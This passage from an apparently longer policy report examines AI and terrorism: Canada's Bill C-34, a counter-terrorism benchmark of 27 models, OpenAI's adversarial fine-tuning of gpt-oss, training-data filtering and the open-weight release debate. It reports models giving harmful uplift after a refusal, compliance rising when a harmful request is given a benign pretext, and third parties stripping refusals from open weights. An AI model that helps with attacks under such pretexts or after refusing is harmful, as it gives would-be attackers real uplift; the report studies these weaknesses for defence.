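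Luke Neilson, of a legal advocacy group campaigning against the bill, argues in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that a service can't find the conversations the law covers without examining a vast number of lawful ones. He says unclear duties and fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue would push companies to send doubtful cases to the police, who might obtain private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to get.

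His point about scanning is weaker in OpenAI's case, because the company already scans conversations and would keep doing so without the bill. His point about incentives is harder to answer, because a company that fails to report a killer faces lawsuits and a summons from ministers, while a harmless person it reports may never find out. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights that the bill could affect.

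### Would stricter reporting push people to local models?

If people expect a chatbot to report them, some will be more guarded and others may switch to a model that runs on their own computer. Neilson predicts that Canadians will censor themselves, but he offers no measurements. There also seems to be no good evidence on how many people would switch.

The few known cases suggest that blocked users turn to easier substitutes than running a model locally. The Tumbler Ridge attacker returned to ChatGPT with another account after the ban, and the biology researchers whom Anthropic blocked turned to models from Anthropic or other companies. But provider records would not show a move to a private machine, and a police report is a stronger reason to hide than a refusal or a lost account.

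A user notices a ban immediately but may never learn of a referral to the police. Bill C-34 would forbid a social media company from telling users that it has reported their posts to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the user and alerted nobody else. This is the worst combination for displacement, because it gives a dangerous person a reason to leave and gives the police no information.

Stricter reporting would probably work best against people who act on impulse or never think about who might read their messages. Someone who spends months preparing a biological attack has more time to consider the risk and would be more likely to choose a private model. Many of the people who switched to private models would be harmless, including some with violent thoughts who might have accepted help if they had felt able to mention those thoughts. Despite these drawbacks, silence isn't a better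 policy, because a provider that recognises a plotter and never tells the police can only refuse his requests and close his accounts, and he can escape both by downloading a model anyway.

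## The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark: models that no longer refuse

Someone who downloads a model avoids the provider's staff and records, but the model may still refuse to help him. Developers train most open-weight models to decline harmful requests, as they do closed ones. Until 2026, little public evidence showed how well that training holds up against would-be terrorists. On 1 July that year, Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, launched its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark at the United Nations. The organisation's press release for the launch, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), calls the benchmark the first AI test built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse.

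The pilot put simple questions to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models ranged from small ones to their developers' flagships. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had listed (151 in its press release). The testers asked each question once, in English, and did not rephrase it if a model refused.

For that reason Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a floor. That is fair for the models' output, since a real user can keep asking after a refusal. But the results don't establish a minimum level of danger to the public, because someone who gets a useful answer may be unable or unwilling to carry out an attack with it.

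### How often the models helped

The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, a model opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, which the testers call hedged compliance. Scoring only the opening sentences would count these responses as refusals.

About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable uplift over a web search. That is roughly three-quarters of the 43 per cent of responses that were not full refusals. Both the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) and the introduction to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) misreport this result as a third of the chatbots. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer on a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive subject that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine of them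 gave technically accurate content that someone could act on.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular model. Most of the sample was open-weight, and two models were stripped. If every model answered the same number of questions, leaving out those two would raise the share of full refusals from 57 to about 61 per cent. Each model gave only about 90 answers. For a model that refuses half the time, the sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way, so small differences in the rankings mean very little.

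The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting hold of firearms. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional threats similar priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons suggests that safeguards have gaps even in the category that already gets priority. Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, thinks developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

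Compliance also depended heavily on the reason a user gave. It rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the testers replaced an openly harmful purpose with a benign one and left the technical content unchanged. A provider can check a stated purpose against account details and the user's earlier conversations. A model on a private machine usually has access only to the conversation, so even an unaltered open-weight model is easier to mislead than the same model hosted by a provider that makes these checks.

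### The stripped models

Refusals are a weaker safeguard in open-weight models because anyone who holds the weights can remove them. The pilot included two models that third parties, not the original developers, had altered to remove refusals. One complied with 89 per cent of requests and the other with 100 per cent.

Two models are too few to show how stripped models behave in general, although few refusals were to be expected. The percentages also measure only how willing the models were to comply. A model can comply but give a wrong answer, and removing its refusals can make it worse at other tasks. To judge how dangerous a stripped model is, a government would need to know what it can do when it complies. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss examine this more directly for biology.

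*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes from this that a developer can assess a closed model with its refusals and monitoring in place, but should assess an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of the weights after release. The same ability may therefore be acceptable in a closed model and dangerous in an open-weight one. By this standard, a good refusal score for an open-weight model is reassuring about casual users but provides almost no evidence about determined ones.

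Hadley wants developers to try removing the refusals from their own models before release and to publish the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks it may be right to restrict the release or not release the model at all. He wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release that included such a test, though OpenAI's work on gpt-oss seems close to what he is asking for. He considers open-weight models very valuable and does not want them banned. Tech Against Terrorism would rather governments focused on how people evaluate and distribute them.

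### Better than a web search?

Critics of uplift claims usually object that the information is already on the internet, so the pilot tried to measure what models added beyond web search. For each question, an automated agent ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar amount of time. Graders compared the result with the model's answer, and only the difference counted as uplift. Kapoor and colleagues' framework for marginal risk requires this sort of baseline.

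However, if the search agent gives up early or misses an obscure page, the model's answer looks more valuable than it is. The time limit on the search makes sense if the question is whether a model saves time, but someone who has set aside six months for an attack can search for much longer than a chatbot takes to reply. The pilot may also understate what the model gives a real plotter, who may be far less competent than the imagined searcher and might not find the right pages or understand them.

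Grading is also difficult. A confident wrong answer helps no one, so graders had to judge whether answers on chemical or biological subjects were accurate. That takes specialists, who can still disagree about whether an amateur could follow the text.

Hadley concedes part of the objection. He told DW that "a determined person will eventually find most information", and that models change how quickly, easily and comprehensively they find it. He is much more worried that chatbots hold a conversation, since it is one thing to find a manual and "quite another to have a bomb-making coach". This is plausible, and it is the best reason to think that a model offers something a search engine doesn't. But the pilot couldn't test it with single questions, and measured something closer to access to a manual.

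The comparison also leaves out closed models and last year's open-weight models, so an answer that easily beats a web search may still be no better than what a plotter could already get from those models.

### Why "open versus closed" was not the dividing line

The two safest models in the pilot were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model developed in Abu Dhabi. MiniMax, a Chinese model, came just after them. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones.

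A separate set of tests gives this some support. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores nine developers on how their models handle harmful requests, with higher scores for safer behaviour. In the category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, scored 62.8, slightly above Google's 60.9 and well below Anthropic's 85.7. On one set of direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, Z.ai scored 95.3, about the same as the leading closed developers. But the three lowest overall scores in the category belong to developers known for open-weight models, and the worst was 9.4. Some open-weight developers evidently train their models to refuse about as well as their closed competitors do, while others do far worse.

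Closed models fail as well. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a November report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office's investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

All these findings concern refusal and don't change the difference in visibility. When a closed model answers a dangerous question, the provider has usually kept a record of the exchange and may still ban the user or call the police. If an open-weight model running on the user's own computer refuses the same question, nobody else knows that he asked, and he can try a different model. The pilot therefore doesn't show that open and closed models are equally safe.

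It would be just as wrong to assume, after Tumbler Ridge, that the first man is certain to be caught.

### Would a terrorist want one?

The counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel* published both sides of this argument in 2026. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that AI makes terrorists more efficient, but that there is little evidence that it transforms what they can do. Their article appeared in May, before the pilot.

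Glazzard and colleagues start from the idea of affordance, meaning what a tool allows a particular user to do, whatever its designer intended. The Provisional IRA, for instance, used cheap parking timers in its bombs in the 1970s. According to lists drawn up by other researchers, terrorists tend to favour technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple, reliable, adaptable and hard to detect. Glazzard and colleagues admit that nobody has validated these lists empirically, but find them a useful starting point.

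Judged this way, chatbots clearly help with propaganda and with research on targets, but they mostly speed up work that a terrorist could already do on a laptop. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons would still demand a great deal of skill. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in them in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. Glazzard and colleagues also think that exaggerating the threat is itself harmful because it diverts money and attention from other counter-terrorism work. They recall that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

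Hadley replied that he agreed with nearly all of their reasoning but that it supported a conclusion they did not intend. If terrorists prefer tools that are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt, he argued, then a frontier model with its refusals removed, running on private hardware, is close to ideal. It is also hard to detect because no provider is involved.

Glazzard and colleagues suggest that fear of surveillance may be one reason terrorists have made limited use of AI, and they note that using it can give the authorities advance warning or evidence. They do not discuss models that people run on their own machines, which is a gap in their argument because most of that deterrent disappears there.

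But Hadley's ideal tool combines qualities found in different models. The models that are cheap and simple to run at home are small, while frontier models are very large. Hadley concedes that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) is out of reach for an individual with home hardware, but suggests that somebody could offer a stripped frontier model as a service from a permissive country. That might well happen, but the plotter would then need an account with a company that could read his messages, and he would be relying on its indifference.

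A local model is also harder to use than a commercial chatbot, which works on a phone within a minute or so. Evidence from the pilot and the Accountability Office suggests that the chatbot will quite often help. Someone who gives no thought to being watched has little reason to take more trouble for what may be a worse answer. Local models should therefore appeal mainly to cautious plotters, who are probably a minority but are also the most likely to persist with a long and technical plot.

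Another problem with the contrast between efficiency and transformation is that enough efficiency can change what a person can do. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke, in a study of Islamic State's innovation, find that AI only moderately worsens the likelier scenarios, such as operational planning, but add that small gains can compound over time. A lone amateur might give up on a plot that takes a year of reading but finish one that takes a month. Saving time on reading would help him much less with a biological weapon, which also requires difficult practical work.

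### What the recorded plots show

There is now evidence of people using generative AI to help with terrorism. As recently as 2025, Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, said that without further evidence of its use, the threat from generative AI was "purely theoretical", according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists over 30 publicly known cases of people using AI for practical help with terrorism, other extremist violence or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. ICCT, which looks only at Europe and North America, has identified at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025.

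These counts make it hard to still treat the use of AI in attack planning as hypothetical, but they don't refute the larger claim that AI adds little beyond efficiency. The tracker records cases in which AI assisted, and any or all of those attacks might have gone ahead without it. As chatbots become more widely used, more attackers will have used one, whether or not it made a difference. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects a lot more attacks to involve AI, but not a lot more to happen because of it.

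The most detailed evidence of practical gains comes from an organised group, Boko Haram. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 of its former members in Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Both main factions had set up specialist AI units, and foreign jihadists had come to train their commanders. This is much heavier use than Glazzard and colleagues allowed for two months earlier, when they cited an observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI. But Juelich doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible, so her findings fit their word "efficiency" reasonably well.

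The known cases offer no such support for Hadley's argument about private models. There appears to be no publicly known terrorist plot in which the plotter ran a model on his own machine. Where accounts name the tool, it is a commercial service. The man behind the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion of January 2025 asked ChatGPT for guidance on explosives, according to ASIS International. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a Finnish school that May had used it to write his manifesto, DW reports. Boko Haram's AI units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, and switched accounts when a company blocked one. Some extremists share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. However, the tracker's totals do not show where each model ran, so they could include a local case.

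Any list of this kind would undercount local use. An expert who gave evidence to the UK parliament, quoted by DW, said that chat logs increasingly turn up in court filings and forensic reports. But conversations with a private model exist only on the user's equipment, which investigators have no reason to search until other evidence leads them to the user. Hadley also points out that prosecutions reflect what people were doing months or years earlier, when open-weight models were weaker and a plotter had less reason to want one.

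How much an absence of cases would prove depends heavily on the size of the undercount. Suppose that one in ten plotters who use AI runs a local model (an invented figure), and that a list of 30 plots contains none of them. If local users come to light as often as the others, this would happen by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. If they come to light half as often, it would happen about 20 per cent of the time, and if a quarter as often, about 44 per cent. A list with no local cases would therefore be decent evidence that local use is not common among plotters, but poor evidence that it is absent.

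The undercount is probably smaller for attacks that take place. Police who search an attacker's home normally take the computers, and a large model on the disk is not hard to recognise. The missing cases would mostly be plots that were abandoned or have not yet been discovered. The lack of a known case involving a locally run model is therefore fairly good evidence that such models have not played a large part in completed attacks so far, but much weaker evidence about what cautious people may be preparing.

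None of this is direct evidence about a large biological or chemical attack. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Juelich wrote with Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and Jordi Weinstock, appeared in October 2026 and treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as still to come. It examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to one, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the attack may occur. The predictions are falsifiable, which partly answers the complaint that this field relies on speculation.

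After such an attack, the first question for the dispute over private models would be where the model ran. If the attacker had used an ordinary chatbot account, the provider would have had a chance to notice him, and investigators could ask why it didn't. If he had used a downloaded model, the companies that released and distributed it could have acted only before he got his copy.

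## OpenAI's gpt-oss tests: how dangerous an open model could be made

The developer of an open-weight model has to find out how dangerous it is before anyone downloads it. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that determined attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests, or to be better at causing harm, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or withdraw access. So OpenAI's researchers altered the larger model themselves, as a capable attacker might, and measured what it could do.

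*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a version an attacker has altered. On one set of biological questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than human experts.

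### A misuser with a large budget

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. Such an attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do extensive further training on it. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best training methods. The team made one version that almost never refused requests and scored no worse on general tests, and trained another to do well at biology and to use a web browser. They released neither version and described the training only in outline.

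Hardly anyone planning an attack alone has such skills or money, so the test was deliberately pessimistic. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly argues that the largest open-weight models take so much computing and expertise to retrain and run that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But once someone has made a harmful version, others can share it, and an amateur needs only to find a copy.

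OpenAI's outside reviewers did not examine every form of this problem. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. This case was outside the scope of the review, although it is one of the more plausible ways for an amateur to get a model they couldn't have made themselves.

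OpenAI tested whether the altered model would reach the danger level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the researchers used question sets as proxies, most of them harmless in themselves.

### How close it came to the experts

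The table shows the four main biology tests, where higher scores are better. All the experts had relevant PhDs or comparable specialist knowledge.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Accuracy of written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an individual at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
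| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54%; the median expert scored 42% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below |

The altered model was much better at answering questions about biology than at working out why an experiment had failed. The 80 per cent figure for tacit knowledge is a demanding comparison because it scores the experts as a group, using the answer most of them chose for each question. Most individual experts did worse than gpt-oss on this test.

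Sources disagree on whether gpt-oss outperformed o3, OpenAI's closed model and the researchers' main point of comparison, on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that gpt-oss was 1.2 percentage points behind, and that the best models came within five points of the experts. In the model card, o3 also scores higher. But Wallace and colleagues write that the altered gpt-oss was one point ahead. They tested a near-final version of the model rather than the released one, which may explain the conflict. The gap is small either way, so gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on this test, though it was still behind on the other three.

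Performing below o3 was only limited reassurance about gpt-oss because, according to METR, o3 was itself close to OpenAI's threshold for High and had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, the exception being ProtocolQA. Less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT Agent, another closed model, which it treated as High in biology. The judgement that gpt-oss fell below the High threshold therefore seems to have depended heavily on its weakness at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

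Outsiders can't check that judgement, because OpenAI has not published its threshold. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic decision based on test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them.

The review improved the tests. METR made six recommendations that it considered urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five and partly addressed the sixth, which concerned criteria. For example, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in procedures after METR pointed out that the altered model's training had included nothing close enough to ProtocolQA. But the reviewers could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, so they could not ask for a much longer attempt to make the model dangerous.

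Wallace and colleagues also admit that they may not have reached the model's full capability, because their training dataset was fairly small and the tools they gave the model were basic. A patient attacker with more data or better tools might do better, but would lack OpenAI's staff and methods.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI gave two main reasons for going ahead. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in biology even after the hostile training. The company also decided that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download.

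Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the four, but often by very little. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and the four models did not clearly differ on the long-form questions. It clearly beat all three only on TroubleshootingBench. The researchers concluded that the release might contribute a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

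OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a browser, but not the others. If anything, this strengthens OpenAI's case, since the Chinese models would probably have scored higher with the same treatment. It also means the models already available to download in August 2025 were more capable than their scores suggest.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek. SecureBio ran four further biology tests for the company and found that the altered gpt-oss averaged three to five points more than DeepSeek and about the same as o3. While the tests were under way, two other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. That made it much easier to say that releasing gpt-oss added little, although its own capabilities had not changed.

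### How small steps add up

Suppose that a model becomes seriously dangerous when it scores 25 points more on some test than today's best open-weight model. Developers then release a series of models, each three points better than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little. The ninth release takes the total gain to 27 points and crosses the line, but it looks no worse than the eight before it. (These figures are invented.)

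The reasoning behind each release is sound if that release is considered alone. If an attacker can already download an equally good model, withholding another will barely affect him, which is why Kapoor and colleagues ask about marginal risk. But each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, and no developer is accountable for the total increase in risk. Measurement error makes the individual increases harder to detect. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a real three-point gain could look like chance.

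Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach high or critical levels of capability "even without any clear step change improvements". In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call comparison with existing models a "moving target". They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

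Developers could set a fixed limit before they test a model. METR would like them to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each release. This would stop a developer from changing its own limit, but a competitor could still release a model under a looser limit, or none. A company that held back would then lose users, while attackers downloaded the competitor's model. Absolute limits therefore need to apply to the whole industry, so governments will probably have to set them.

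### How far the 2025 results are out of date

Closed models now score far above the results that reassured OpenAI. In 2025 every model tested on TroubleshootingBench fell short of the expert score, but GPT-6 Astra has since passed it. On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, where experts average about 22 per cent, o3 scored 43.8 per cent in 2025. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, beating every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an even stronger model from June that beat all the human experts on each of four knowledge tests, including one on niche biology that only a handful of specialists know.

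The evidence on open-weight models is less direct. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight and closed models, and none had matched its virology score by April. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by only about four months. Zhang cites an older estimate of six months to a year, from the research institute Epoch AI.

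Even the slowest of these estimates implies that open-weight models are now more capable than the 2025 tests showed. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so with a lag of a year, open-weight models would have matched it by about April 2026 and ChatGPT Agent by July. On SecureBio's estimate, they would have matched GPT-5.5 by about August, but on the slowest estimate they won't until spring 2027.

These dates are rough because a model can be four months behind in general and further behind in biology, particularly if its developer removed biological material from its training data. Still, it would be unwise to assume in December 2026 that the best open-weight models remain below OpenAI's High level. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach it.

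A direct test would be much better than this extrapolation. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model whose developer planned to release the weights, but it focused on cyber capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). To repeat OpenAI's experiment on a model like this, a government would have to retrain it to be as dangerous as possible in biology, which is expensive. The test would be worth the money because its result would be relevant to every copy that people have downloaded.

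SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures how readily models answer dangerous questions. It contains 542 prompts written by experts, 398 of which a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Among 52 models from ten major developers, the most cautious closed models refused nearly all of these 398. The most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half, so an attacker may not need a model whose safeguards have been removed.

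The same tests show an advantage of keeping a model closed. Over about three months, Google sharply increased the share of dangerous prompts that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused by adding checks outside the model, without making it less willing to answer harmless questions. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't replace the copies people already have.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

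Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals can use it. Developers could instead filter documents about hazardous biology out of the training data. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing material, which takes data, money and skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the choice of training data as an important way to make open-weight models harder to misuse.

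OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cuts mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it didn't.

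One explanation is that the same facts appear in many documents, so halving a dataset does not halve what a model knows. Wallace and colleagues suggest the result may also be mildly reassuring, because if the missing data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by putting it back. They didn't try this, and they list restoring the data among the ways someone might get more out of the model than they did.

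*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested much more thorough filtering. Its central claim is that leaving hazardous biology out of the training data can give an open-weight model safeguards that resist tampering. This addresses the main weakness of refusals, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them if someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. No one has yet developed a safeguard against this that users cannot remove.

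OpenAI's results suggest that this weakness matters. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their altered biology model to removing its refusals and letting it browse the web. A filtered model with a browser might recover part of what its developer left out. But web searches pass through outside companies, so a user who relies on them gives up some of the privacy of running a model locally.

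Filtering could still be a serious obstacle for an amateur. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers to technical questions online, and the same may be true of models. A model trained without material on the subject might choose a poor source or miss a conflict between two sources. Its user would have to know which documents to give it, which is part of the expertise he wanted from the model. Nobody seems to have tested this in large models on realistic tasks. Such tests should be a priority because they would show whether filtering stops amateurs or only delays them.

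Even a very good filter protects only future models. It also makes them less useful to people developing vaccines, who need much of the same virology that would help an attacker. Developers can probably accept that loss more easily in a small programming model than in a flagship that they want scientists to use.

### Should developers publish the weights at all?

In 2025 a researcher who worries mainly about AI escaping human control estimated how many people would die if developers published the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, while closed models had good safeguards. The rough estimate was about 100,000 expected deaths a year, an average over many possible years, most of which would have no serious attack.

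The estimate depends mostly on the chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, which the researcher counted as killing about 30 million people. The researcher estimated that open-weight models of this kind would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths, so a total of 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.3 points or many deaths from other attacks. The estimated increase and the death total don't come from data, and both depend on how many people are willing to attempt such an attack and at least slightly competent to carry it out, which is very hard to know.

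The researcher doesn't think that people who share this worry should campaign against such releases. They argue that open weights let scientists outside the big companies study and modify capable models, and make the public more aware of what AI can do, both of which could make an AI takeover less likely. The researcher put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent, so even a small reduction would save more lives in expectation than would be lost because of the releases. But they would not campaign for release either, and want developers to remove virology from the training data and support the screening of DNA orders. Release would probably become a mistake once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help to design new biological weapons.

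This argument fails if a takeover is very unlikely, because the researcher accepts that the releases would otherwise do more harm than good. It also depends on outside safety researchers making real use of the most capable open-weight models. Critics replied that these researchers mostly work with much smaller ones. If so, developers could preserve most of the benefit by publishing small models and keeping the largest closed. That seems to be the strongest objection, although it weakens as small models improve and as researchers get better tools for studying large ones.

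A more ordinary case for openness does not depend on predictions about takeover. Özcan and colleagues point out that open weights give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they couldn't otherwise use, and let independent researchers test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that keeping some models closed could hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power. Gpt-oss nearly matched o3 on OpenAI's main test of health conversations, so it could be valuable to a clinic that can't afford a commercial service or send patients' data abroad. These benefits are spread over a very large number of people, only a few of whom would use the models to do harm.

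The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. Its main concern is highly motivated attackers, who may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Publishing weights could therefore make other companies' safeguards less effective too.

In 2024, NTIA found that models gave attackers no more help than the internet did, so there was little reason to restrict open weights on biosecurity grounds. Models have since beaten experts on tests relevant to biological weapons. Zhang notes that NTIA and the UK's AI Security Institute have both recognised restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. Each developer therefore decides for itself.

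Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system, in which more capable models would face stricter conditions before release and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. This makes more sense than a single rule for all open-weight models. Their earlier *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. Banning all open-weight models would remove many harmless tools to control a few powerful ones.

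The hardest part would be giving weights to verified users, because any one of them could leak a copy. A developer can avoid this by giving vetted scientists access through its own service, where it can also record what they ask. Those who need the weights themselves, to study how a model works or to keep patients' data on their own machines, would lose something important. For most of them the loss would be limited, since few hospitals or university laboratories could run the very largest models anyway. A lone attacker would also be unlikely to have the hardware to run them.

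## Kimi K3: the strongest open models and what one person can run

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, unveiled the model in mid-July 2026. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that the company published the full weights on 27 July on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, its nearest open competitor, has 1.6 trillion, and Moonshot's earlier K2 has 1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*.

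So the best open-weight model is not the best model that one person can run unobserved. People who warn about private AI often quote the large model's scores and then describe the privacy of a small one. The strongest open-weight model is now K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes it as the same base model with further training, so it should need about as much memory as K3.

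### Why K3 does not fit on a home computer

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the model's weights in fast memory. The space they need is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each one. Developers often train with two bytes per weight and then round the weights to save space. At half a byte, each weight can take only 16 different values, and K3 needs

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

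At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 would need 5.6 terabytes. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists the actual download as 1.56 terabytes. That is 11 per cent more than the simple estimate of 1.4 terabytes, presumably because the files store some parts of the model more precisely. These figures exclude working space, the memory the model uses to keep track of the conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

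An ordinary laptop might have 16 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights alone are nearly 90 times too big for it. They are still 44 times too big for a top gaming graphics card, which has 32 gigabytes. Heavier rounding can't close that gap, because fitting K3 on the card would mean storing each weight in less than a tenth of a bit, and even a whole bit can only distinguish between two values. K2, at half a terabyte, is also about 16 times too big for the card.

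K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parts to process each word. This greatly reduces calculation but saves little memory, because the parts it needs keep changing and all of them have to be available. The design is therefore not enough to let a home computer run K3, though some people assume it is.

Keeping a copy is much easier, since 1.56 terabytes fits on an ordinary disk. A disk is far too slow to replace memory in normal use, but someone who keeps a copy could run it later if better hardware becomes affordable. Closing the 44-fold gap would take a long time, and smaller models will probably reach K3's level first.

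A very rich person could buy machines that can run K3, and some engineers and scientists can use them at work, but most amateurs can do neither. If an employee ran K3 on his employer's machines, no AI provider would see what he did, but his employer might have records of it and his colleagues might notice.

### What the British and American testers measured

The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, came out on 23 July, a week after K3's launch. The testers asked models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which they think would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American systems reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

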